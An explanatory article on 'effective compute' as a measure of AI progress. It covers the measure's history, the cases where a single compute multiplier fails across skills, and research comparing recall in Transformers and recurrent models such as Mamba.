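# Limits of effective compute: AI gains that differ by skill or have no compute equivalent

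## What effective compute measures

Effective compute is a measure of AI progress that puts extra computing power and better methods on one scale. Computing power is easy to count, but better algorithms, cleaner data and new ways of training have no natural unit. Researchers therefore estimate how much extra computing power would have produced the same improvement without the new method. The measure is now common in work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

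### How developers make and score a language model

A language model estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of one. The estimates depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set by training, and large models have many billions of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each token of a very large body of text from the tokens before it, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this stage as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, since text that a model predicts well takes little space to store. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader rewards the good attempts, and the procedure makes such attempts more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for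 pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers). For pretraining, it is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation throughout. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens needs about 10^25 FLOP, roughly what the largest models used when the paper was written.

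Researchers measure the quality of the result separately, in several ways. Prediction loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. The loss is therefore also called "log-perplexity".

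Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured the losses it published for 13 of its models on one fixed set of text from its own codebase, so they can be compared with each other but not with anyone else's. Loss also leaves out a major part of training because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

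A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems scored by the share solved. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks, which makes it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 on any single test. A capability index addresses this by estimating one score per model from results on many tests. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI estimates from 41 benchmarks. It gives a model a higher value for doing better on harder benchmarks. An ECI of 160 has no meaning in itself, so Epoch AI also converts index values into the expected score on each benchmark.

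### The shifted curve

Effective compute is easiest to understand from a graph. A series of models is trained with the same older method, using more and more compute, and each model takes the same test. The horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount by ten, and the vertical axis shows the test score. The resulting line is the baseline curve, which shows the score the older method reaches at each level of compute.

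Researchers can then change the method, by filtering the training data or altering the network's design, and train a second series. If the change helps, the new models reach each score with less compute, so their curve lies to the left of the baseline. The horizontal distance between the curves is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the older method would need to match the new method's score on that test. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, so a sideways shift is a multiplication. In symbols, if B(C) is the baseline score at compute C, and a new run at compute C scores s, then the gain g is the number that makes B(g × C) equal to s. Effective compute is g × C.

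Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^25 FLOP using a new method, and the model solves 60% of a test. The older method gets 50% with the same compute and needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach 60%. The gain is 3, so the run has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, although the computers performed only 10^25 operations. In most cases, nobody has carried out the larger run with the older method, so analysts have to extrapolate that method's curve beyond the models that exist. The gain was measured on one test, and it describes the new method as a whole only if other tests also give 3.

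The graph can show a sideways gain (the same score for less compute) without an upward one (a higher score for the same compute), though people usually assume that the two go together. Anson Ho, in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, gives the example of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, a roughly thirtyfold saving. But if the largest model in existence took 10^25 FLOP to train, developers couldn't use distillation to beat it with another 10^25 FLOP. Crediting a distilled model with thirty times its compute is therefore a fair description of the saving, but it is misleading about what a bigger training run would achieve. Part of the saving also arises because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the large model.

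A gain can also change with the scale of training. In one set of experiments that Ho cites, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had a gain over the older LSTM design of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. From here on, "gain" means the gain at one fixed scale, except where scale is the subject.

### Where the measure came from

Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by the number of operations they need. To sort a list of n items, quicksort needs about n log n operations on average, while many simpler methods need n squared. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, wanted a similar measure for machine learning, where researchers mostly reported record scores and ignored the compute used to reach them. They took as a fixed target the 79.1% that AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off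 the wave of interest in neural networks, scored on the ImageNet test. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the model's first five guesses. They then trained AlexNet's successors, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that score.

By 2019, EfficientNet could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, with 44 times less training compute. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass used half as much compute. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, while hardware following Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the same period. The 44-fold figure depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the same calculation would have given a 30-fold reduction.

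Hernandez and Brown used effective compute to combine this efficiency trend with the growth in training compute. The compute of the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency had grown 25-fold by 2018, so they multiplied the two and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They were comparing against the 2012 methods with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They called this the more speculative part of their work and warned that separate efficiency gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

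Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), replaced the retraining with a statistical fit to published results and found effective compute doubling about every nine months, with a confidence interval from under four months to over two years. Ho and colleagues then took the approach to language models, using some 231 of them from 2012 to 2023. Their starting point was a known regularity, a scaling law, that links loss L to model size and data:

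L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the parameters N and the training tokens D grow. The paper replaces N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a 2020 model counts as larger than it is. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A separate estimate put the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over earlier designs at 7.2, though the data were consistent with anything from 3.3 to 45.7.

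This is good evidence that methods improved quickly, but weaker evidence that the improvement was a clean sideways shift, because the equation assumes one. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, making newer curves steeper, and these fitted nearly as well. The equation also guarantees that every gain is finite, because an old method can get arbitrarily close to E with enough parameters and data. The fit also leaves out everything that happens to a model after pretraining.

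*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or prompting it better. Because the techniques help with different tasks, the paper compares them by converting each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which it calls a common currency. Most of the techniques were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a 20-fold increase. The conversion makes it possible to compare browsing's gain on one task with prompting's gain on another, but it doesn't mean that browsing makes a model better at algebra.

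### Who relies on it

Forecasters care about effective compute because a model that needs less compute arrives sooner. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of human-level AI originally put the median date around 2050. According to Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI, Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated progress in software, and Cotra's own latest estimate is probably in the 2030s.

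AI companies think in the same terms. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls such gains "compute multipliers" and says that they typically shift the curve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, quotes his example of a 2x multiplier, which cuts the cost of scoring 40% on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million, and the cost of scoring 60% from $100 million to $50 million. The factor is the same at both scores, as it would be for an ideal sideways shift. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, has also included an informal estimate that techniques applied after pretraining are worth a factor of 3 a year. Ho notes that the company gave no reasoning for this estimate.

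Effective compute is probably used most in the debate over whether AI progress would speed itself up if AI systems did the research. In the standard model, doubling cumulative research effort multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one bigger, even with no new hardware. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and they depend on assumptions about effective compute. Ho thinks several of them assume a threefold yearly gain when the true figure is closer to tenfold, and correcting this would raise r several-fold. He also thinks much of the measured gain came from scaling up a few older inventions, which would lower r.

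Policy proposals have begun to use the idea too. Pachocki has suggested that companies agree on common limits based partly on prediction loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support this in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but object that if the limits don't also cover algorithmic progress, companies will keep finding better methods and storing them up. They argue that companies could use those methods to catch up very quickly once a limit was relaxed or broken.

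### When skills improve unequally

A better method is often not equivalent to more compute, though all of these uses treat it that way. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, as an improvement as big as the Transformer, "at least on some benchmarks". The gain is unlikely to be as large on a test of factual recall. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall ECI with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. One number may not be enough to describe a method that helps mathematics far more than factual recall.

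Effective compute is harder to apply when a method makes something possible for the first time. A text-only model cannot describe a photograph, so no amount of training compute would let it match the score of a model that accepts images. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts image and other non-text input, reasoning and reinforcement learning in a category of advances that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. Hernandez and Brown anticipated this problem in 2020. They suspected that new capabilities, including AlexNet itself, were a larger part of progress than the gains they could measure. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, so their measurements began with it. They wrote that some comparisons would yield an astronomical number without much meaning, and in those cases they recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

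## When one number can describe a gain

A short formula states when one gain describes a method on every skill. Let f_i(C) be the score that the older method reaches on skill i with training compute C, and let g_i(C) be the new method's score with the same compute. The gain on that skill is

m_i = f_i⁻¹(g_i(C)) / C

The inverse function f_i⁻¹ gives the compute the older method needs to reach a given score. Davidson and colleagues use this formula when they have enough older models to fit a curve. Otherwise they use a lower bound. If a small model with the new technique beats a larger model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's.

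One number m describes the method only if m_i = m for every skill. In that case g_i(C) = f_i(m × C) for all i, so the new model has the same scores as a model trained with the older method and m times the compute. The curves can still differ between skills. For example, mathematics scores can rise steeply with compute while recall scores rise slowly, as long as the new method shifts both curves left by the same factor m.

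Even on a single skill, m is one number only if the scale and the rest of the training recipe stay fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the source of the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers that Ho cites, replaces the single gain with a function of compute. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), many past improvements need this treatment because they lower prediction loss by more at larger scales. When the gain varies with scale, its size also depends on whether it is measured at the old method's score or the new one's. Suppose a new method raises a score from 20 to 40 with the same compute. If the old method needs 100 times the compute to reach 40, the gain is 100 measured at the new score. If the new method needs only a tenth of the compute to reach 20, the gain is 10 measured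 at the old score.

Gains on one skill may also fail to multiply. Starting from a modern Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues reversed four design changes made since 2017. The separately estimated gains multiplied to 3.55, but the combined gain was only 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T. Reversing one change at a time therefore overstates how much each contributed to progress.

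### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with one unit of compute (C = 1) and tries a new method on three skills. The numbers here are invented.

| Skill | Older method's score at compute C | Older score at C = 1 | New score at C = 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 + 10 log10 C | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Recall | 40 + 15 log10 C | 40 | 43 | about 1.6 |
| Proof-writing | 30C / (C + 1) | 15 | 50 | none exists |

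In mathematics, the older method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. It needs 20 more points to reach 40, which takes two tenfold increases, so the gain is 100-fold. Recall rises by 15 points per tenfold increase. The new method adds only 3 points, a fifth of that, so the gain is 10^0.2, or about 1.6-fold.

Proof-writing has no compute-equivalent gain because the older method's score, 30C / (C + 1), stays below 30 however large C is. It scores 15 at C = 1, 27.3 at C = 10 and 29.7 at C = 100. Setting the formula equal to 50 gives C = −2.5, which is impossible because compute can't be negative.

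The usual average for ratios is the geometric mean, which is 12.6 for the gains in mathematics and recall. With 12.6 times the compute, the older method would score 31 in mathematics and 56.5 in recall. The new model scores 40 and 43, so the average understates its mathematics and greatly overstates its recall. The ordinary mean of the two gains, 50.8, gives a closer mathematics score but a recall score of 65.6.

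Neither mean exists once proof-writing is included. If the analyst treats its gain as infinite, the average becomes infinite, however little weight proof-writing has, and a method that scores 50 gets the same average as one that scores 90. If the analyst substitutes a large finite number, the average depends on the number chosen. The geometric mean of the three gains is 54 if proof-writing counts as a gain of 1,000, and 541 if it counts as a gain of 1,000,000. The median can still be calculated because it needs only the order of the gains. Here it is 100, and it would still be 100 if recall had not improved at all.

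### Three meanings of "infinite"

A gain can seem infinite because the older method could not, even in principle, reach the new score with any amount of compute. The text-only model faced with a photograph is one example. Davidson and colleagues give another, software "agents" that let a language model run code, store notes or browse the web. No language model can do these things on its own, however large it is, so the researchers call the gain "not meaningful" in such cases and suggest comparing two agent designs instead. For some tasks, complexity theory can prove that such a limit exists.

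Sometimes the ceiling exists only in the fitted curve. The example above treats the proof-writing curve as known, but in practice an analyst would have to choose a curve to fit to a handful of models. If those models used between 0.25 and 1 unit of compute, the line 15 + 16.6 log10 C would stay within about one point of 30C / (C + 1), and a test with a few hundred questions would be too imprecise to distinguish them. The line reaches 50 at a compute of about 128. The measurements therefore fit both a gain of 128 and an unbounded gain.

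Published estimates depend on which curve is fitted to the scores. To estimate the gain from reasoning training, Epoch AI fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, so a score above its top has no compute equivalent. For Minerva, a model tuned on scientific and mathematical text, Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The line never levels off, and one of the gains it gave was equivalent to 1,200,000 times as much compute. The researchers thought some of their estimates were implausibly high and took this as a sign that the line did not capture how scores rise.

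The measured size of a gain also depends on the target score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu note that early image classifiers "might need arbitrary amounts of compute" to match recent ones. Nearly all progress is credited to algorithms if the target is hard enough, but much less if it is easy. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the choice of target could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate of the pace of progress by about a factor of ten.

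People may also call a gain infinite when the older method would need more data or hardware than exists. The gain is then finite, but the training run it refers to could not take place. For example, a gain of 1,000,000 on a run of 10^25 FLOP with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens implies a run with 100 trillion parameters and 17 quadrillion tokens, since parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Epoch AI warns that a very large implied run may be "a purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough pretraining data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than that of xAI's Grok 4. Developers could add synthetic data (text written by models), but this would probably change how scores rise with compute, so the extrapolated curve would no longer describe the run.

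Only a ceiling that holds in principle is permanent. A larger experiment can show that a ceiling estimated from a fitted curve was wrong, and a shortage of chips or data can end.

### Neutral and biased technical change

The economist John Hicks drew a similar distinction between inventions in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). In an economy that produces output Y from capital K and labour L, an invention is neutral in Hicks's sense if, for a given mix of capital and labour, it raises the output from an extra machine and an extra worker in the same proportion. Economists can then write Y = A × F(K, L), and a rise in the single number A describes the invention completely. An invention is biased if it raises one of these outputs more than the other. Economists often describe a biased invention with two multipliers, as in Y = F(A_K × K, A_L × L).

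A better seed that raises every farm's harvest by 20% is neutral. A harvesting machine that replaces workers is biased, and its benefit depends on the farm, so no single percentage describes it. It helps a lot where labour is scarce and expensive, and very little where there are plenty of workers and no money for machines.

Effective compute has the same form, with skills in place of inputs and the gain m in place of A. A method with equal gains on all skills is neutral, and one number describes it. A method with a gain of 100 in mathematics and 1.6 in recall is biased, and its overall gain depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains.

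Researchers have measured whether AI progress improves the use of some training inputs more than others. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated separately how much image classifiers improved each year at using compute and at using data. The improvement for compute was clearly positive, while the improvement for data was about an eighth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Language models may differ. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho attributed most of their gain to better use of data and less to better use of parameters, though small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this. Neither result shows whether gains are equal across skills, because one study used a single image test and the other used prediction loss.

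### The case for one number

The best argument for using a single number is that one underlying factor, θ, may drive all skills. The score on skill i is then h_i(θ), where each h_i is an increasing function with its own shape. With the older method, compute C produces θ = F(C), so the baseline curve is f_i(C) = h_i(F(C)). If a new method changes only how much θ a given amount of compute produces, raising it to F(m × C), the score on skill i becomes h_i(F(m × C)) = f_i(m × C), so every skill has the same gain m.

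Unequal rises in score are therefore not enough to reject a single number. A method could add 20 points in mathematics and 3 in recall and still be equivalent to the same increase in compute for both, if recall scores rise very slowly with compute.

It also makes a prediction that can fail, because the gain on one skill fixes the scores on all the others. In the example, the gain in mathematics implies m = 100. Recall should then be 70 and proof-writing 29.7, but the new model scores 43 and 50. The proof-writing score is the bigger problem, because no value of θ can produce it. Mathematics keeps rising with compute after proof-writing has levelled off, so θ must still be rising too. The ceiling of 30 therefore comes from h_i, the function for proof-writing, and the new method must have changed something other than θ to exceed it.

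A single number would fail to describe a gain if two real models, one using the older method with more compute and the other using the new method with less, matched on one skill and clearly differed on another. It would also fail if each model led on a different skill, since a model with more θ must score at least as high on everything. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are a mild case, because each leads on a different version of the ECI but only by a few points. A convincing test would give both models the same answering compute, ask enough questions to rule out chance, and keep those questions out of the training data. High correlations between skills would not show that one number is enough, because all skills tend to rise when companies spend more compute, even if each new method favours some of them.

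Some estimates assume from the start that one number can describe a gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on one scale of estimated capability and looks for later models that match earlier ones with less training compute. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but the paper describes this method as quite unreliable because there were so few models to compare. Each model has one position on the scale, so the results cannot show whether mathematics gained more than recall. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI systems that improve their own software. Its model tracks effective training compute but not specific capabilities, which its authors list as a limitation.

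More training compute improves performance on a wide range of tasks, but many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues converted into compute are narrow. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, helps only with tasks that involve arithmetic. The single-factor argument is so more plausible for compute itself than for the techniques measured in effective compute.

### Old and new paradigms

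A sentence in Forethought's paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* started a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about which method's curve should be the baseline. The paper expresses AI progress in years, counting a tenfold rise in effective compute as roughly one year at the recent pace. It argues that 30 years of progress in a single year would take either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a "major paradigm shift" that allowed massive progress without a significant rise in effective compute.

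One reader found the second option confusing. The reader argued that if capabilities have gone up, effective compute has gone up by definition, because it is the amount of compute the old paradigm would need for the same performance. The reader wondered whether the answer was meant to be "infinity", meaning that no amount of compute in the old paradigm would be enough.

According to the reply, the gain is finite, but its size depends on which paradigm is the baseline. In a new paradigm, each doubling of compute might improve capabilities as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. A method worth a 100-fold increase in compute in the new paradigm, or about 6.6 doublings, would then be worth roughly a 10^20-fold increase in the old one.

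The reply assumes a steeper curve, which the old method could match with enough compute, but the reader's suggestion assumes a ceiling. With a ceiling, counting "years of progress" also fails, because no number of tenfold increases in compute would bring the old method up to the new score.

Gundlach and colleagues found the steeper-curve effect when they extrapolated results for existing designs to mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the network for each token, trained with more compute every year. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers stays constant at 2. The LSTM baseline is suitable for comparing today's progress with the past. A developer planning the next training run needs the Transformer baseline, because fast growth against an old method does not guarantee any improvement on current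 ones.

Changing the baseline also makes some unbounded gains measurable. Once the new method in the example has its own proof-writing curve, researchers can measure the next method's gain against it, much as Hernandez and Brown began their series with AlexNet. The jump from below 30 to 50 still can't be measured against either baseline, because the old curve never reaches 50 and the new series starts after the jump.

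## Language models with equal prediction loss but unequal recall

A single number cannot describe a gain if two models match on one skill but clearly differ on another. Researchers have found such pairs by comparing Transformers with designs that need less compute to process long texts. The two kinds of model often have almost the same prediction loss, and sometimes the Transformers' loss is higher. But the Transformers are much better at finding and repeating something from earlier in the text.

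### Attention and fixed-size memory

A Transformer uses earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, uses the softmax function to turn the matches into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. Every earlier token stays available, so the model can pick out one name from a long document. However, the stored keys and values grow with the length of the text, and the compute that attention needs in training grows with the square of that length.

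A recurrent model instead keeps a state, a fixed quantity of numbers that it updates after each token. The LSTM is an older example, and state-space models such as Mamba, from 2023, are newer ones. Linear attention, a close relative, drops the softmax, which lets the model add all its keys and values into one matrix of fixed size:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

Here k_t and v_t are the key and value of token t, and the model reads the matrix by multiplying it by a query. In all these designs, processing a new token takes the same amount of computation however much text came before it. But the model has to compress the text before it receives the later tokens that determine which parts matter.

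Three skills depend heavily on earlier text. Associative recall means completing a pairing that has already appeared, such as predicting "Rice" after "Tim" when "Tim Rice" has been mentioned once before. Copying means reproducing a passage exactly, such as a serial number from the start of a prompt. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, such as continuing "cat: chat, dog: chien, horse:" with "cheval".

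A model with a fixed-size state can reliably copy random sequences only up to a limited length. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log2 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so 1,000 of them carry about 15,600 bits. If the state has fewer bits than that, some different sequences must lead to the same state, and the model will produce the same copy for all of them. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a random sequence of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, a model whose state can take M different values has a chance below M / D^L of copying it exactly. Each missing bit halves this bound, so a state that is 10 bits too small succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts.

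The proof holds for any number of parameters and any amount of compute for updating the state, so more training compute does not help unless the state also grows. But real models usually have large states. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens, and that a model with enough room might still not learn to use it. Experiments are therefore a better guide to current models than the theorem.

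### How an average hides a missing skill

Suppose a model needs recall to predict 2% of the tokens in a text, and lacking this skill adds one nat to its loss on each of those tokens. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms. One extra nat means the model gives the right token about 2.7 times less probability.) This raises the average loss over all tokens by 0.02 nats.

The 0.02-nat difference in loss looks like a very small difference in compute. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained two Transformers on the same 10 billion tokens. The larger one used 2.5 times as much compute and reached a loss of 2.25, compared with 2.40 for the smaller one. At that rate, 0.02 nats corresponds to only about 1.1 times as much compute. An analyst who saw only the loss would conclude that a slightly longer training run could close the gap.

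The two Transformers were among 17 models, spanning five architectures, that Arora and colleagues trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same text but was rare in the training data, so a model was unlikely to have memorised the pair. Recall tokens were 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between the Transformers and the designs that need less compute. The table shows three of the models, each with about 360 million parameters. Hyena and RWKV do not use attention.

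| Model | Compute per 2,048 tokens (trillion FLOP) | Loss on all tokens | Loss on recall tokens | Loss on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6.23 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| Hyena | 5.03 | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| RWKV | 4.31 | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |

RWKV's whole deficit is on the recall tokens, since it was slightly better than the Transformer on everything else.

The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over Hyena in these experiments is about 1.1 on all tokens but at least several dozen on recall tokens. Hyena's loss on all tokens fell from 2.45 to 2.31 as its compute roughly doubled. If that trend continued, Hyena would reach the Transformer's 2.25 with about 1.1 times the Transformer's compute. On recall tokens, a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens still did worse than a Transformer with 70 million parameters and 10 billion training tokens.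 The Hyena model had 20 times the parameters and five times the data, which is about 100 times the compute by the 6 × N × D approximation, though the true ratio is somewhat lower because Hyena needs fewer operations per parameter. The two gains come from models of different sizes, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Controlled comparisons

Jelassi and colleagues found the same mismatch in models that other groups had already trained. They compared the Pythia models, which are Transformers, with Mamba models of similar sizes trained on the same data. Mamba generally had slightly lower loss at each size. They gave each model an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. A single underlying factor can't explain this result,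 since the large Mamba predicts text better than the small Transformer.

Prompt order also affected results in a related task, where the model had to find a short string in a text and output what came after it. The fixed-state models did badly when the string came after the text, but they did as well as the best Transformer when it came first, since they then only had to store the part that followed the match.

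In another experiment, the researchers trained models from scratch to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The Transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than the best fixed-state models. The LSTM never learned to copy strings of that length, although it was also smaller, with 40 million parameters against about 160 million for the others. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was worth 7.2 times as much compute as earlier designs, but that figure is for text prediction, so it is a poor guide to copying ability.

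Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained a Transformer and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same data. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 averaged 68.6% on five common tests and the Transformer averaged 67.9%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Mamba-2 scored 29% and the Transformer scored 46%.

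Mamba-2 had roughly as much knowledge as the Transformer. When the researchers left out the answer choices and measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the right answer, the two scored within about a point of each other. Mamba-2 was worse at linking an answer to its letter, which requires looking back at the list of choices. It also learned less from examples. Adding five solved questions to the prompt raised the Transformer's MMLU score from 38% to 46% but barely changed Mamba-2's.

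Extra training improved Mamba-2's MMLU exam score much more than its phone-book recall. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7% on MMLU, more than the Transformer scored after 1.1 trillion. The Transformer's effective compute gain on MMLU at the smaller scale was therefore at most a factor of about 3.2, though the longer runs also used different training settings. On the phone-book test, Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens after the shorter run and about 1,000 after the longer one. The Transformer was nearly perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the longest text it had trained on. The fixed-state models' wrong numbers usually shared several digits with the right one, which suggests that the state stored the phone book imprecisely.

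Attention is worse at some tasks, though. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park et al., 2024) compared small models trained on in-context learning tasks that did not involve language. Mamba did as well as the Transformer at fitting simple functions to examples. When the models had to retrieve one of 32 stored lists of numbers, Mamba's error was 0.15 in a test with 16 look-ups per prompt, while the best Transformer's was below 0.000001. Mamba did better on a task called sparse parity. Each example had ten inputs, each +1 or −1, and the answer was the product of two of them. The model had to work out which two from the examples. The Transformer stayed at chance level even with 24 layers and a million training steps, but Mamba learned the task with two layers.

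Each design outperforms the other on at least one test where the other's score reaches a ceiling, so the gain can't be measured as a multiple of compute. The models were small and the ceilings were observed only in experiments, so the results don't show that either gain is unbounded in principle. They do rule out a ranking in which one architecture is worth a fixed multiple of the other's compute.

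*Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result for Mamba, which closely matched Transformers on both simple function fitting and language tasks. The two results are compatible if success depends on whether a short summary of the examples is enough. To fit a linear function of 20 inputs, a model needs only 230 running totals, however many examples it reads. A phone book of random numbers cannot be summarised this way. "In-context learning" therefore covers tasks with very different memory needs, so even a separate gain for that one skill could be misleading.

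### A few heads, and the incentive to train them

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced much of the gap to a few components. An attention layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. In multiple-choice questions, one head gathers the text of each option into a single token, and a head in a later layer picks the option that fits. In a pruned version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, disabling either head cut the MMLU score from 66% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Its score on tests of knowledge stayed at 39%.

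State-space models use the same two steps, but their heads spread their weight over neighbouring tokens and separate the options less sharply. Bick and colleagues trained a recurrent copy of Llama by making each of its layers imitate the corresponding layer of the original. The copy scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. Putting back one attention layer raised the MMLU score to 50%. Most of the other layers made little difference or lowered the score.

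Recurrent models may recall text poorly because they lack room to store it or because they never learn to use the room they have. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) points mostly to the second explanation. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, using softmax attention or one of four kinds of linear attention. Recall tokens made up 1.7% of the test text. Kimi Delta Attention, the best of the linear designs, had a loss 0.02 nats lower than softmax attention on ordinary tokens but 0.12 nats higher on recall tokens. When the earlier mention was at least 512 tokens back, its loss was 0.33 nats higher.

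Averaged over all tokens, Kimi Delta Attention's loss is about 0.018 nats lower than softmax attention's. Effective compute based on loss would therefore show a small gain for Kimi Delta Attention, even though it is clearly worse at recall. Its loss on distant recall tokens is 0.33 nats higher, but these tokens are only about 0.3% of the text, so the difference raises its average loss by just 0.001 nats.

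Storage capacity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to recall. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single linear-attention layer directly on recall, with the same state size as a layer of their language models, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 random pairs from a 16,000-token text. In smaller tests, the number of pairs a layer could retrieve grew in proportion to its state size. Increasing the parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million without enlarging the state made little difference.

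Recall tokens make up a small part of the average loss, so the average can hide poor recall, and ordinary training gives a model little reason to improve it. For the last 20% of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with a longer context. The models then matched an ordinarily trained softmax model on distant recall tokens. They used no more tokens or training steps, but general prediction became slightly worse. An architecture's gain on recall therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the design. The earlier experiments compared architectures under recipes that gave recall very little weight, so they probably overstate how much of the recall gap is permanent.

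### Do hybrids remove the problem?

Many developers now build hybrids, which keep a few attention layers and make the rest recurrent. Waleffe and colleagues built one with 4 attention layers out of 56. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests and perfectly answered questions about phone books of up to 5,500 tokens. Among current models, Qwen3.5 4B has three recurrent layers for every attention layer and Granite-4.0-H 1B has nine, according to *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026).

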